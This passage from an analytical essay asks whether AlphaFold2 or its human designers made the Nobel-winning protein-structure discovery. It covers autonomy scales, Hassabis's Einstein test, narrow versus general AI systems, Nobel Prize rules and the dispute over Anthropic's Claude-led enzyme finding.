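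This is better evidence for crediting people than the ablations are. AlphaFold1 and AlphaFold2 both learned from the PDB, and people made the changes between them. If the new design can do as well with a small fraction of the structures, the improvement from 2018 to 2020 came mainly from the researchers' ideas. Jumper told the BBVA Foundation that building in knowledge of how proteins fold let the network "learn dramatically more efficiently from the existing data".

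OpenFold's success also supports the tool view. The group followed DeepMind's published description and trained a network from scratch to the same ability in about 50,000 hours of processor time. A chemist who follows Mullis's instructions will likewise get copies of DNA. If written instructions reliably produce the solution, the credit naturally goes to whoever wrote them. The retraining was not fully independent, since OpenFold's extra training examples were structures that AlphaFold2 had predicted, but the results with 10,000 chains suggest that OpenFold could have done nearly as well without them.

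However, Ahdritz and colleagues report that the small, briefly trained models did not learn the less common local patterns in protein chains, or the approximate energy function that Roney and Ovchinnikov found in the full AlphaFold2. That energy function is the best candidate for something the network discovered by itself, and the design and a short course of training were not enough to produce it.

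It is not possible to say that AlphaFold2 was, for example, 80% human, because its success depended on both the design and the training. The training would have produced something like AlphaFold1 without AlphaFold2's design, and the design would have produced nothing without training. Asking for each one's share is like asking how much of a field's area is due to its length. It is still possible to say what caused an improvement, and people were mostly responsible for the one that won the prize.

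### AlphaFold2 on scales of autonomy

Researchers have proposed several scales for how independently an AI system does science, and AlphaFold2 ranks near the bottom of each one considered here. In Sam Rodriques's three waves, it belongs to the first, AI as an assistant. On Kitano's scale, it is a system for a complex task that people have defined in advance. AlphaFold2 does not decide which questions to answer, which experiments to run or which data to analyse. Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, told Ahart that an AI scientist would have to make these decisions.

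Other systems rank higher but have produced much smaller results. Gabe Gomes and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built Coscientist, which uses language models to plan chemical reactions and robotic equipment to carry them out. James Zou's group at Stanford gave an AI system a published paper and the data behind it. The system found that certain immune cells in people with Covid-19 were more likely to swell up as they died, which the paper had not explored. Zou says the system is "beginning to autonomously find new things".

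The finding about swelling cells is unlikely to win anyone a Nobel Prize, but the system had more control over what it found than AlphaFold2 did. A system's autonomy is separate from the importance of its results, and so far the most important result in this area has come from one of the least autonomous systems.

These scales measure how many decisions a system makes, not how hard its task is. A robot that picks its own next experiment from a list of ten ranks above AlphaFold2, which solved a problem that biologists had been unable to solve for half a century. This ranking is reasonable for judging whether AI can replace scientists, but less helpful for deciding who deserves credit for a solution.

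### Recognising what matters

Stefan Hell's standard for discovery also supports the tool view. He counts recognising a finding's importance as part of discovering it, and he told Times Higher Education that people have come very close to Nobel-winning discoveries without noticing what they had.

Hell's argument explains why an output can be new, true and valuable without being anyone's discovery, which the prizes for PCR and cryo-electron microscopy leave unclear. AlphaFold2 has predicted more than 200 million structures, and probably nobody has looked at most of them. Some may contain the key to a disease, but it would be strange to say that AlphaFold2 has already discovered that key if neither the model nor any person knows it is there.

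Hell's comparison of Erikson with Columbus weakens his argument, though, because he also mentions that the Spanish thought they were heading for India. They did not recognise what they had found, at least at first, yet he still credits them with the discovery. His example supports the claim that a discovery must have large consequences, but it doesn't settle whether the discoverer has to understand them. AlphaFold2's predictions have had large consequences.

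Omar Yaghi imagines future discoveries coming from "a room full of bees working hard to arrive at an answer", with the people who created the system getting the recognition. This describes the 2024 prize rather well. But he is predicting whom committees will reward, which does not establish that the system itself discovered nothing.

Hell's standard does little to counter the claim that training produced the discovery of how to predict a protein's structure from its sequence, since the importance of that problem was never in doubt. The team's work on AlphaFold's design remains the strongest evidence that people made that discovery.

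### If AI systems design the networks

The tool view relies on people having designed AlphaFold2, but an AI system might design its successor. If it did, the researchers would lose their best claim to the discovery and could take credit only for the problem, the data and the test.

Some scientists expect AI to take over much more of their work. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 chemistry prize, told Times Higher Education that Anthropic's Claude Code had become equivalent to a colleague, and that AI and robots would do all experiments automatically in less than ten years. Ahart mentions that the Tokyo company Sakana AI is trying to automate machine-learning research with language models, which includes the kind of work that Jumper's team did. Neither Levitt's forecast nor Sakana's attempt shows that AI will take over this work.

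Good evidence would have to rule out that people supplied the ideas. Asking a current AI system to redesign AlphaFold1 would prove little, because its training data almost certainly include papers about AlphaFold2. The test needs an unsolved problem, and RNA structure is a good candidate. The PDB held only 1,664 RNA structures when Ahdritz and colleagues wrote, and they trained on small samples partly to see whether a design like AlphaFold2's could work for molecules with so little data.

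In such a test, people would give an AI system the known RNA structures, the sequences, computing power and CASP's scoring method. The system would design and train a network, which would enter the next blind round. A win would be impressive, but the researchers would also have to publish the full record of the project, including every instruction they gave and every design that failed. If they had picked the one good proposal out of 500 from the system, they would have made the crucial decision themselves.

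The kind of design the system produced would also matter. A program that tries different numbers of layers is choosing among options that people specified. Inventing something like the Evoformer's use of triangles, where a fact about geometry suggests a new way to pass information around a network, is a different kind of achievement. Other researchers could run ablations, removing first the parts that the AI system had invented and then the parts it had taken from published human work, to see which removal lost more of the improvement over earlier methods. They would need to remove parts in combination as well as one at a time, given what happened with the sequence databases.

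A defender of the tool view could still point out that people built the system that did the designing. One reader made this point in a comment on the Times Higher Education article, asking who creates and programs AI and answering "Humans" each time. But this is true of any AI system that people build. If it settled who made a discovery, no AI could make one whatever it did, and there would be no reason to forecast the milestone or to study what AlphaFold2 learned.

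A defender of this view who thinks AI could reach the milestone has to say which decisions it would need to take over. Gil's list of questions, experiments and data is one reasonable answer. By her standard, even a win in the RNA test would fall short, because people would have chosen the question and supplied the data. But someone who credits Jumper's team mainly for their design would find it much harder to call the winning system just a tool.

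## Whether a system built for one problem can count

AlphaFold2 only predicts protein structures. Someone could credit it with the whole discovery and still doubt that forecasters can learn much from it. It shows that AI can produce a great result, but forecasters also want to know how many more will follow and how soon.

Suppose that 20 important problems are ready for a system like AlphaFold2, that each needs its own team for two years, and that the world has five such teams. If everything goes well, the teams will solve two or three problems a year and finish all 20 in eight years. A general system that could do the same work might attempt all 20 at once and then look for more, but it might also fail at all of them for the same reason. Success on one problem would therefore be strong evidence about a general system's chances on the other 19, while AlphaFold2's success is much weaker evidence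 about other problems unless they closely resemble protein structure.

### Problems that suit AlphaFold's approach

Hassabis sets three conditions for a suitable problem: a vast number of possible solutions, a clear objective, and plenty of data or a good simulator. Go meets all three. It has about 10^170 possible positions, winning is a clear objective, and a computer can simulate the game perfectly from its rules. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned which moves looked promising and searched only those.

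Protein structure also fits well, since a chain has far too many possible shapes to check one by one. Anfinsen proposed that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, which makes free energy a natural objective to minimize, but DeepMind used a more convenient one, the prediction error. AlphaFold2's training lets it avoid nearly all the wrong shapes without searching through them as AlphaGo searches through moves.

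AlphaFold2's training data came from the Protein Data Bank. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis calls the roughly 150,000 structures then known "just about enough data". Less may have been enough, because OpenFold later came close to full accuracy when trained on 10,000 protein chains. But OpenFold used AlphaFold2's design, which DeepMind had developed using the whole archive.

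A "virtual cell", which Hassabis has wanted to build for over twenty years, only partly fits. Biologists would run experiments on a simulated cell and use the laboratory mainly to confirm the results. AlphaFold3 predicts how pairs of molecules interact, but Hassabis points out that interactions in a cell cascade through many more molecules. He would start with a single pathway and then try a yeast cell.

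A cell has a vast number of possible states. Biologists also have a lot of data, though many of their methods destroy the cell, so they can't follow what it does next. The objective is the hardest part, because no single score covers everything a cell does. A model could predict which genes become active and still get the cell's growth wrong. Researchers can choose a smaller problem that has a score. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did this in 2025 with its Virtual Cell Challenge, in which teams predict how turning down one gene changes the activity of others. A team could win that competition and still be a long way from the virtual cell Hassabis wants.

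General relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, hardly fits. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses it as a case study of discovery with very little data. The best-known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which shifted by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein also had no list of candidate theories to search. He first had to think of gravity as the curvature of space and time. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks a current language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but could not have come up with them.

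Agreement with experiment would not have been a sufficient objective either, as the history of Einstein's earlier theory, special relativity, shows. In 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for signs that the Earth moves through the ether, the substance physicists thought carried light, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shrink as they move through it, by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein later explained the same result without an ether. A program that scored theories only by how well they fitted this experiment would not have scored Einstein's above Lorentz's. It could also have scored theories on simplicity, but someone would have had to define simplicity for it.

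### What the PDB and CASP supplied

Few open problems come with a data archive like the PDB. In a lecture at Cambridge in March 2025, Hassabis repeated a rule of thumb from his biologist friends, that finding one structure takes a doctoral student four or five years. He used it to estimate that AlphaFold's 200 million predictions represent about a billion years of work. By the same rule, the 170,000 structures available to DeepMind represent about 700,000 to 850,000 years of work. These figures must be too high, since many structures take far less time, but DeepMind could not have produced such an archive for a single project. Experimenters had deposited the structures for their own reasons, in a common format, and anyone could download them.

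CASP scored predictions against answers that existed but that no competitor had seen. DeepMind's researchers knew after CASP13 how far AlphaFold1 fell short, and could measure each change they made on the way to AlphaFold2. For most open problems, nobody has the answer. A team that proposed a new cause of Alzheimer's disease might need years of experiments to test it, rather than getting a score out of 100 from an assessor a few months later. A failed drug trial could mean that the cause was wrong, that the drug was poor or that treatment began too late.

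Hassabis told his Cambridge audience that CASP was part of what attracted him to protein folding. DeepMind began the project in 2016, almost as soon as its team returned from the AlphaGo match. The company chose a problem that was ready for its methods, so its success is a poor guide to how AI would do on scientific problems in general.

Even a general model that can suggest ideas in every field still needs a way to test which of them are right. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, thinks breakthroughs come from pairing a model that generates ideas with a robust evaluator made for the particular field, according to Sequoia Capital's summary of his views in *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution*.

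### Could an AI have discovered relativity?

Hassabis has proposed a much stricter test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Train an AI only on what people knew before one of Einstein's great discoveries, and see whether it makes the discovery itself. The details have changed from one telling to the next:

| When | Knowledge up to | What the AI must reach |
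|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1901 | Special relativity (1905) |
| February 2026 | 1911 | General relativity (1915) |
| Winter/Spring 2026 | 1910 | General relativity (1915) |
| October 2026 | 1901 | Einstein's discoveries of 1905 |

The September version comes from the transcript in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025), the February one from Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, and the 1910 version from Hassabis's conversation with Manyika. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports the latest wording, from a Wall Street Journal profile. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) covers the same profile but still gives the 1911 version.

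The training cutoff affects how much help the AI gets. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and had realized, in 1907, that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration, which became his starting point for general relativity. An AI trained on everything up to 1911 could read both. An AI with a 1901 cutoff would face a different task, with Lorentz's early work but neither of Einstein's ideas. Besides special relativity, Einstein's 1905 discoveries include his explanation of how tiny particles jiggle in a liquid and his proposal that light comes in separate packets of energy.

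Hassabis thinks today's systems would fail because they lack "true creativity". They may be able to prove a given conjecture, but they can't yet come up with an important new one. His usual example is AlphaGo, which found new strategies for Go but could not have invented a game as elegant as Go. The same point applies to AlphaFold2, which cannot propose any question at all, though Hassabis does not make that comparison. He instead criticizes AlphaFold2 for predicting a static snapshot, when proteins move and interact. For AGI, he also wants more consistency from current systems, and Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis* quotes him listing continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory as unsolved.

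In his view, "asking the right question is the hardest part of science." If so, neither AlphaFold2 nor Hassabis and Jumper did the hardest part, because the question came from Anfinsen. A system could make a Nobel-level discovery and still fail the Einstein test, as many human laureates presumably would. *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article on the test, reports a similar objection from Elon Musk, who said that Einstein was so exceptional that the test describes superintelligence rather than general human ability.

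The test is also hard to run. Current models were trained on many accounts of relativity, so researchers would have to train a new one on old texts alone. Berecki reports in *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* that attempts of this kind, including a project called Machina Mirabilis, have not rediscovered relativity or quantum physics. These failures are weak evidence about creativity. Far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model is trained on, so a model limited to that text may be bad at reasoning in general.

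Hassabis expects this to change soon. In the October profile, republished by Mint as *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he said AGI was two to three years away. Earlier in 2026, he had said three to five years. If AGI has to pass his own test, his forecast implies that an AI will be capable of Einstein's kind of discovery by about the end of 2029.

### Whether many narrow tools would be enough

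A human scientist needs only one great discovery to win a Nobel Prize, and a chemistry laureate doesn't have to show that they could have done as well in physics. It seems unreasonable to deny that AlphaFold2 made a discovery because it couldn't make a different kind. Marcus and Brundage's bet excludes systems built for one problem, but they were testing for general intelligence. AlphaFold2's narrowness is a better reason to doubt that similar discoveries will follow than to dismiss this one.

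Even that doubt may be too strong. Hassabis says that "many problems fit this approach," and he especially looks for what he calls root node problems, whose solutions open up new branches of research. If separate tools could solve a few dozen of these and people did the rest of the work, science could change enormously without a general artificial scientist. Microscopes and DNA sequencers are also narrow tools, and they have transformed biology.

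Weather forecasting is one of the best examples so far. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) describes GenCast, a DeepMind system that learned from decades of past weather to produce a range of possible forecasts for the next 15 days. It did better than the leading conventional system of the same kind, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. Weather has the properties Hassabis looks for, since meteorologists have huge archives and can check every forecast within days. But GenCast is a smaller step than AlphaFold2 because it improved a service that already worked well.

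DeepMind's work on new materials shows what can happen when the objective leaves out part of what scientists want. In 2023 its researchers reported that their system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which should be stable enough to be promising. A conventional physics program could estimate whether each crystal was stable, but not whether it would be useful. In 2024 the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the results and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

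In mathematics, a more general system has outdone one of DeepMind's narrow ones on part of the task the narrow one was built for. Hassabis's Nobel lecture lists AlphaTensor, a 2022 system that looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49. AlphaTensor improved on 49 only for a special arithmetic that uses just 0 and 1. In 2025 DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a method that needs 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. AlphaEvolve uses Google's general language model, Gemini, to write programs, scores them automatically and has the model revise the best ones. It can work on any problem for which someone can write a scoring program.

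None of these systems has nearly as strong a claim to a Nobel Prize as AlphaFold2. That could change, because the importance of a discovery often takes years to become clear, but problems as well prepared as protein structure seem to be rarer than Hassabis implied when he said "many". He told his Cambridge audience he hoped that in ten years' time AlphaFold would not look like "an isolated breakthrough", but so far it still looks rather isolated.

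### Google DeepMind's change of course

By 2026 DeepMind was relying less on projects like AlphaFold. In July the Financial Times reported that the company had dispersed the AlphaFold team (the Greek business site ot.gr describes the article in detail). Most of the original members had moved to other work over the previous year. DeepMind confirmed that some had gone to Gemini-based projects, some to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, and some to Isomorphic Labs. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind employees among AlphaFold's original authors had left the company, according to Exame (2026).

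Kohli told the Financial Times that for nine years DeepMind's strategy had been to take on grand challenges, with a single goal for each project. "The strategy has evolved," he said. DeepMind now also builds Gemini-based systems to help scientists with many kinds of problems and eventually to automate parts of the scientific process.

Jumper moved further from work on protein structure than most of his colleagues. Earlier in 2026, he and Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher, joined Code Strike, a Google team formed to improve the company's AI for programming. On 19 June, according to NewsX, he announced on X that he was leaving after nearly nine years to join Anthropic. Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who also worked on AlphaFold, are joining Anthropic too.

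These decisions are some evidence about narrow systems. DeepMind's managers know more than almost anyone about what both kinds of system can do, and they are assigning scarce researchers based on their judgment. If they had seen many more problems as suitable as protein structure, they would have had good reason to keep the AlphaFold team together and give it the next one.

But they had other reasons to move people. Google was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in programming, which is worth a great deal of money whether or not it leads to scientific discoveries. A team that has largely solved its problem also has less reason to stay together. DeepMind has not given up on narrow work, since enzyme design and fusion are still fairly specific problems. In his announcement, as quoted by NewsX, Jumper gives no scientific reason for his move. Even if the company's managers expect more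 from general systems, that doesn't prove such systems will make Nobel-level discoveries, and it has no bearing on whether AlphaFold2 made one in 2020.

### OpenAI's mathematics

Two recent results in mathematics allow a comparison between narrow and more general systems. In September 2025 DeepMind and university mathematicians reported new singularities, points where a quantity such as a fluid's speed becomes infinite, in three sets of fluid equations that are related to Navier–Stokes but simpler. Researchers chose the equations and trained neural networks specifically to solve them. A year later OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem itself, which it attributed to an unreleased model.

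In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Passing this check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, although people still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one they wanted to prove. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so it is too early to treat all 722 as established.

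If most of OpenAI's results hold up, one model will have solved hard problems in several branches of mathematics. AlphaFold2 could not have worked across subjects like that. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a proof checker can reject a wrong answer without an experiment. The Greek article on the Einstein test says the Navier–Stokes result does not pass it, and quotes Giorgos Evangelopoulos, who compares these systems to someone who finds a needle after other people have built the haystack and pointed to where it might be. OpenAI's results would still be better evidence than AlphaFold2 that more discoveries are coming, at least in mathematics. They would be weaker evidence about biology, where no proof checker can tell whether a proposed cause of a disease is correct.

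## Why two people received the credit, and what a Nobel Prize can show

The names on the 2024 prize don't show whether people or AlphaFold2 made the discovery. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences honoured Hassabis and Jumper, but it could not have named AlphaFold2, whatever the system had done.

### Who can win

The Nobel Foundation lets the Academy award each year's prize for one work or divide it equally between two. If two or three people produced a work together, they share its prize. No more than three people can win in total, and the Academy cannot choose someone who has died.

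Each body that awards a prize decides whether institutions and associations may win it. The Nobel Foundation's *Special regulations for the award of the Nobel Peace Prize* allow this, but its *Statutes for the prizes awarded by the Royal Academy of Sciences*, which cover physics and chemistry, don't mention it. The Foundation's count of laureates lists organisations only under the Peace Prize. If Google DeepMind had won the chemistry prize, it would have been the first organisation to win a Nobel Prize other than the Peace Prize. Even then, the prize would not have named AlphaFold2, which is neither a person nor an institution.

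The rules can change. Project Runeberg's *Sweden*, an early handbook, describes prizes for joint work by "two or more persons" and mentions no limit of three. The bodies that award the prizes now vote on proposals to amend the statutes. A proposal needs at least three of the five votes, and the Academy of Sciences has two of them. They could vote to let an AI win, but in practice, only people could win the chemistry prize in 2024.

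### What the names are worth as evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Here the evidence is that a science prize for AlphaFold2 named only humans:

P(only human names | people made the discovery) / P(only human names | AlphaFold2 made it) = 1 / 1 = 1

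To update a belief, you multiply the odds by this ratio. Someone who put the odds at 3 to 1 before the announcement, whether in favour of people or of AlphaFold2, should still put them at 3 to 1 after reading the names.

If an AI could win, the names on the prize would be evidence of who made the discovery. Suppose the Academy always named people when people had made the discovery, and named an AI half the time when an AI had. Human names would then be twice as likely if people had made the discovery as if an AI had, so seeing them would raise odds of 3 to 1 in favour of people to 6 to 1.

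This calculation assumes that AlphaFold2's work would have won a prize whether the committee credited people or the machine with the discovery. Nobody outside the Academy knows whether that is true. The Academy might be reluctant to reward a discovery it thought a machine had made, since it would still have to give the medals to people. In that case, awarding a prize at all would be slight evidence that the committee credited people. Or the Academy might have been especially keen to honour the first machine-made discovery, in which case the prize would be evidence that it credited the machine.

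Better evidence comes from sources whose content would differ depending on who made the discovery. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper, which gives the committee's reasons, Åqvist writes that the team led by Jumper and Hassabis had "finally succeeded in solving" the problem for single-chain proteins. He could have credited the network instead, but he was explaining a prize for two men and would probably have stressed their work in any case, so his wording is only modest evidence that people made the discovery.

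The committee's private discussions would be more informative, but the Nobel Foundation's statutes keep them secret for at least 50 years, which for this prize means until at least October 2074. Even then, the Academy can open its files only for historical research, and it may not release material about a named person's research while that person is alive. The official record also omits any disagreement about the decision.

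The published record of the project is stronger evidence. Jumper's account of the design decisions, the ablation experiments and OpenFold's success in retraining the network from DeepMind's description all suggest that people's ideas contributed substantially. For newer systems that plan their own work, researchers can go further and publish logs of every instruction a person gave and every step the system took.

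### Two names out of many

The 2021 paper by Jumper and colleagues has 34 authors. The first author, Jumper, and the last, Hassabis, won the prize. The 32 who did not win include Andrew Senior, first author on the AlphaFold1 paper.

The statutes cover works produced by two or three people, but AlphaFold2 had far more than three makers. Baker's half of the prize took one of the three places, which left two for structure prediction. The Academy could have made Baker wait and given his place to someone else connected with AlphaFold2. If it discussed this, the record is in files that will stay closed until at least 2074.

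Many people outside DeepMind also contributed. Åqvist credits the experimenters who filled the PDB over several decades, some of whom had already won Nobel Prizes for individual structures. A Chemistry World writer says that anyone who ever solved a structure "added a pebble to that pile." The writer recalls that there was only one protein structure in 1957, and that the PDB had about 24,000 by the time the writer was solving one.

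John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP in 1994. The UC Davis Genome Center's *CASP and the Nobel Prize-Winning Breakthrough of AlphaFold* describes CASP as pivotal to AlphaFold's development and validation. Fidelis works at the centre, so the centre has an interest in the claim, but DeepMind did rely heavily on CASP.

The researchers who learned to extract contacts from correlated mutations also have a claim to credit. Åqvist cites a 1994 paper by Göbel, Sander and colleagues for the original idea, and a 2009 paper by Weigt and colleagues for separating direct correlations from indirect ones. AlphaFold2 depends heavily on the 1994 idea, but probably less on the 2009 method, because the network learned for itself which correlations to use.

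Scientific American's *How Does Sharing a Nobel Prize Work?* traces many criticisms of the Nobel Prizes to the practice of naming a few scientists for the work of many. It quotes Caroline Wagner, who studies international collaboration in science and wrote in 2017 that the prize "may no longer reflect the true contributions within 21st-century science." The Academy still follows this practice. It gave the whole 2026 physics prize to Francis Halzen for his part in IceCube, a giant neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice that took seven years to build.

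The cell biologist James Rothman defended the choice of Hassabis and Jumper a year before their Nobel, when the invention of AlphaFold was honoured with the 2023 Lasker Award, a major American prize for medical research. In *Starting at Go*, written for that award, he acknowledges their coworkers and the decades of structural biology behind their work, but says the results became "explosive" when Jumper and Hassabis added their neural networks.

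The strongest reason for singling out the AlphaFold team is that its rivals had most of the same help, so the earlier contributions don't explain why one group succeeded when the others failed. This extends Jumper's point about the PDB, but it justifies a prize for the team better than it justifies choosing two of its members. To assess that choice, an outsider would need to know who had the main ideas and who made the decisions, which a list of authors doesn't show.

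AlphaFold2's absence from the prize would therefore be weak evidence about what it contributed, even if an AI could win. The Academy also left out 32 human authors, and nobody takes that as evidence that they contributed nothing.

### Authors and inventors

Scientific journals and patent offices also require authors and inventors to be human. Since 2023, *Nature* and many other journals have refused to accept an AI as an author, mainly because authors have to take responsibility for a paper. Researchers who use AI report it elsewhere in the paper. For example, *Multifaceted role of POU5F1P1 in regulating its parental stem cell gene, POU5F1* lists AlphaFold2 in a declaration about AI as the source of a protein structure in one figure.

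The US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance in November 2025 that allows only humans to be inventors and treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. To qualify, a person must have conceived the invention, which means having a definite idea of the complete, working thing. If an AI did all of the conceiving, there would apparently be no inventor to name and so no valid patent. A company could therefore have a reason to emphasise its scientists in a patent application and its AI in a press release about the same work.

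Writers who don't have to follow such rules sometimes give an AI equal credit. In *AI #196*, the newsletter author thezvi credits "Claude and Levent Alpoge" with proving the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The author could have left Claude out, so including it is at least some evidence of what he or she believes. But it doesn't show what Claude and Alpoge each did, or that the proof is correct.

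### The dispute over Anthropic's enzymes

A recent dispute in biology shows how hard it can be to establish what an AI did, even with logs. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists." The company published the details in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues. The paper's title credits the agents with the discovery, but all six authors are human.

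Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples and asked them to look for interesting new ones in huge databases of genetic sequences. According to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report in Scripps News, 950 agents worked for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 enzymes, which were narrowed to the 20 most compelling.

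One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in a jumbo phage, a type of virus that infects bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna won the 2020 chemistry prize for that tool. Anthropic named the new enzyme family ARTs, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Nobody has shown what ARTs do or that they can edit genes, so the finding is far from Nobel level.

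Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article, reports that he first came across them in 2022 and that a company he advised filed a patent covering them in 2023. He and his colleagues had not published their work but had shared drafts, data and analyses with Claude. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models.

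Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' transcripts, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre also found it striking that Claude had analysed the same 2022 experiment as his own group, though he admitted that "coincidences happen."

Mestre has a good case that the finding was not new. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times that he and others had been discussing these systems with Mestre for years. But Claude could still have found them without Mestre's help, just as two groups of scientists sometimes make the same discovery independently.

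Yoon and colleagues say their session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They also report signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is useful evidence, because the transcripts could instead have shown a scientist telling an agent where to look. But the transcripts record only the search, and Mestre worried about what the model might have learned beforehand. To rule that out, outside researchers would need access to the training data. They could also repeat the search with a model that Anthropic had trained before Mestre shared his drafts. If the older model found the enzymes, his worry would largely disappear, but if it failed, the reason might be that it was less capable.

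AlphaFold2 did not leave this kind of doubt at CASP14, because the test was blind.

Mestre later told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work, and that he now thought it more likely that "considerably more prior scientific knowledge and human direction" went into the search than the company's description suggested. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* also found no established evidence that Anthropic had used his unpublished research. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that Yoon used to work in Doudna's laboratory.

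But expert authorship doesn't prove that Claude was closely supervised. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that Claude was given a broad direction and had to judge for itself what was interesting in the data, which he called "a real shift". If his account is right, Claude had much more control over its search than AlphaFold2 has over any part of its work.

In November the argument spread to another Anthropic project. It concerned vaults, hollow protein structures of unknown function that researchers had found in animals and plants. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins for possible relatives in simpler organisms and helped choose 44 genes to test. Of these, 15 produced proteins that the scientists could purify, and 7 of those proteins assembled into vault-like structures. Mestre said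 he had been using Claude to write a program for modelling how similar proteins assemble into vaults, and he again found the overlap suspicious. Anthropic denied that his work had influenced the project.

Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults in 1986 and had recently joined the project as an adviser, told *Science* that it was hard to say how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to Anthropic's enormous resources, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). Yuzhen Ye, a bioinformatician at Indiana University, thought the work depended at least as much on conventional experiments as on AI.

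### Why the prize is a poor yardstick

Neither a Nobel Prize nor the lack of one can show whether an AI has made a discovery. The Academy honours at most two works in chemistry each year, so it may never reach some deserving work. Its five-member chemistry committee considers only candidates whom someone else has nominated, and nobody can appeal against the result. Fashion could also affect the choice. In 2024 the Academy gave both the physics prize and half of the chemistry prize to work on AI.

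The prize also usually comes late. Scientific American calculated that the gap between the key research and the prize averaged 20 years between 1901 and 2023. With that average gap, a discovery made in 2026 would win in 2046. AlphaFold2 was faster. DeepMind presented it at CASP14 in 2020 and published the paper in July 2021, and its researchers won in October 2024. In *Who won the Nobel prizes of 2024*, the science writer Ball admits he had ruled AlphaFold out because he thought it was too early.

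Nobel wanted to reward work from the preceding year, but the statutes let the Academy honour older work if its significance has only recently become clear. Omar Yaghi does not expect AI to shorten the wait between a discovery and its prize. He told Times Higher Education that it takes time to develop an invention until it has proved useful to society, and to be sure that it is "not just a flash in the pan." Even if an AI found an answer quickly, other scientists would still need years to build on it.

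None of the science prizes in 2025 and 2026 went to a discovery that an AI had made. The dates of the work, which for 2026 come mostly from NDTV (2026), make this unsurprising:

| Prize | Subject | Date of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 physics | Quantum effects in electric circuits | 1984–1985 |
| 2025 medicine | What stops the immune system attacking the body | 1995–2003 |
| 2025 chemistry | Porous materials made from linked molecules | 1990s |
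| 2026 physics | High-energy neutrinos from distant space | Detected by 2013 |
| 2026 medicine | Optogenetics | From the 1990s |
| 2026 chemistry | Reactions that amplify a small excess of one mirror-image form of a molecule | 1986 and 2003 |

Even if an AI had made a Nobel-worthy discovery in early 2025, the discovery would probably not have won a prize yet. Suppose it had a 3% chance of winning by October 2026. The lack of a prize would then be 97% likely if the discovery had happened and certain if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 0.97, so two years without an AI-made discovery among the winners is very weak evidence that none exists.

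### A judgment that AI companies don't control

The best argument for using the prize as a yardstick is that AI companies don't award it. They have a stake in how their own work is judged. After Anthropic announced its enzymes, shares in gene-editing companies fell, and Anthropic itself expects to go public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Thezvi's newsletter *AI #191* reports that 58% of Anthropic's employees expect Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, a forecast it considers much too cautious.

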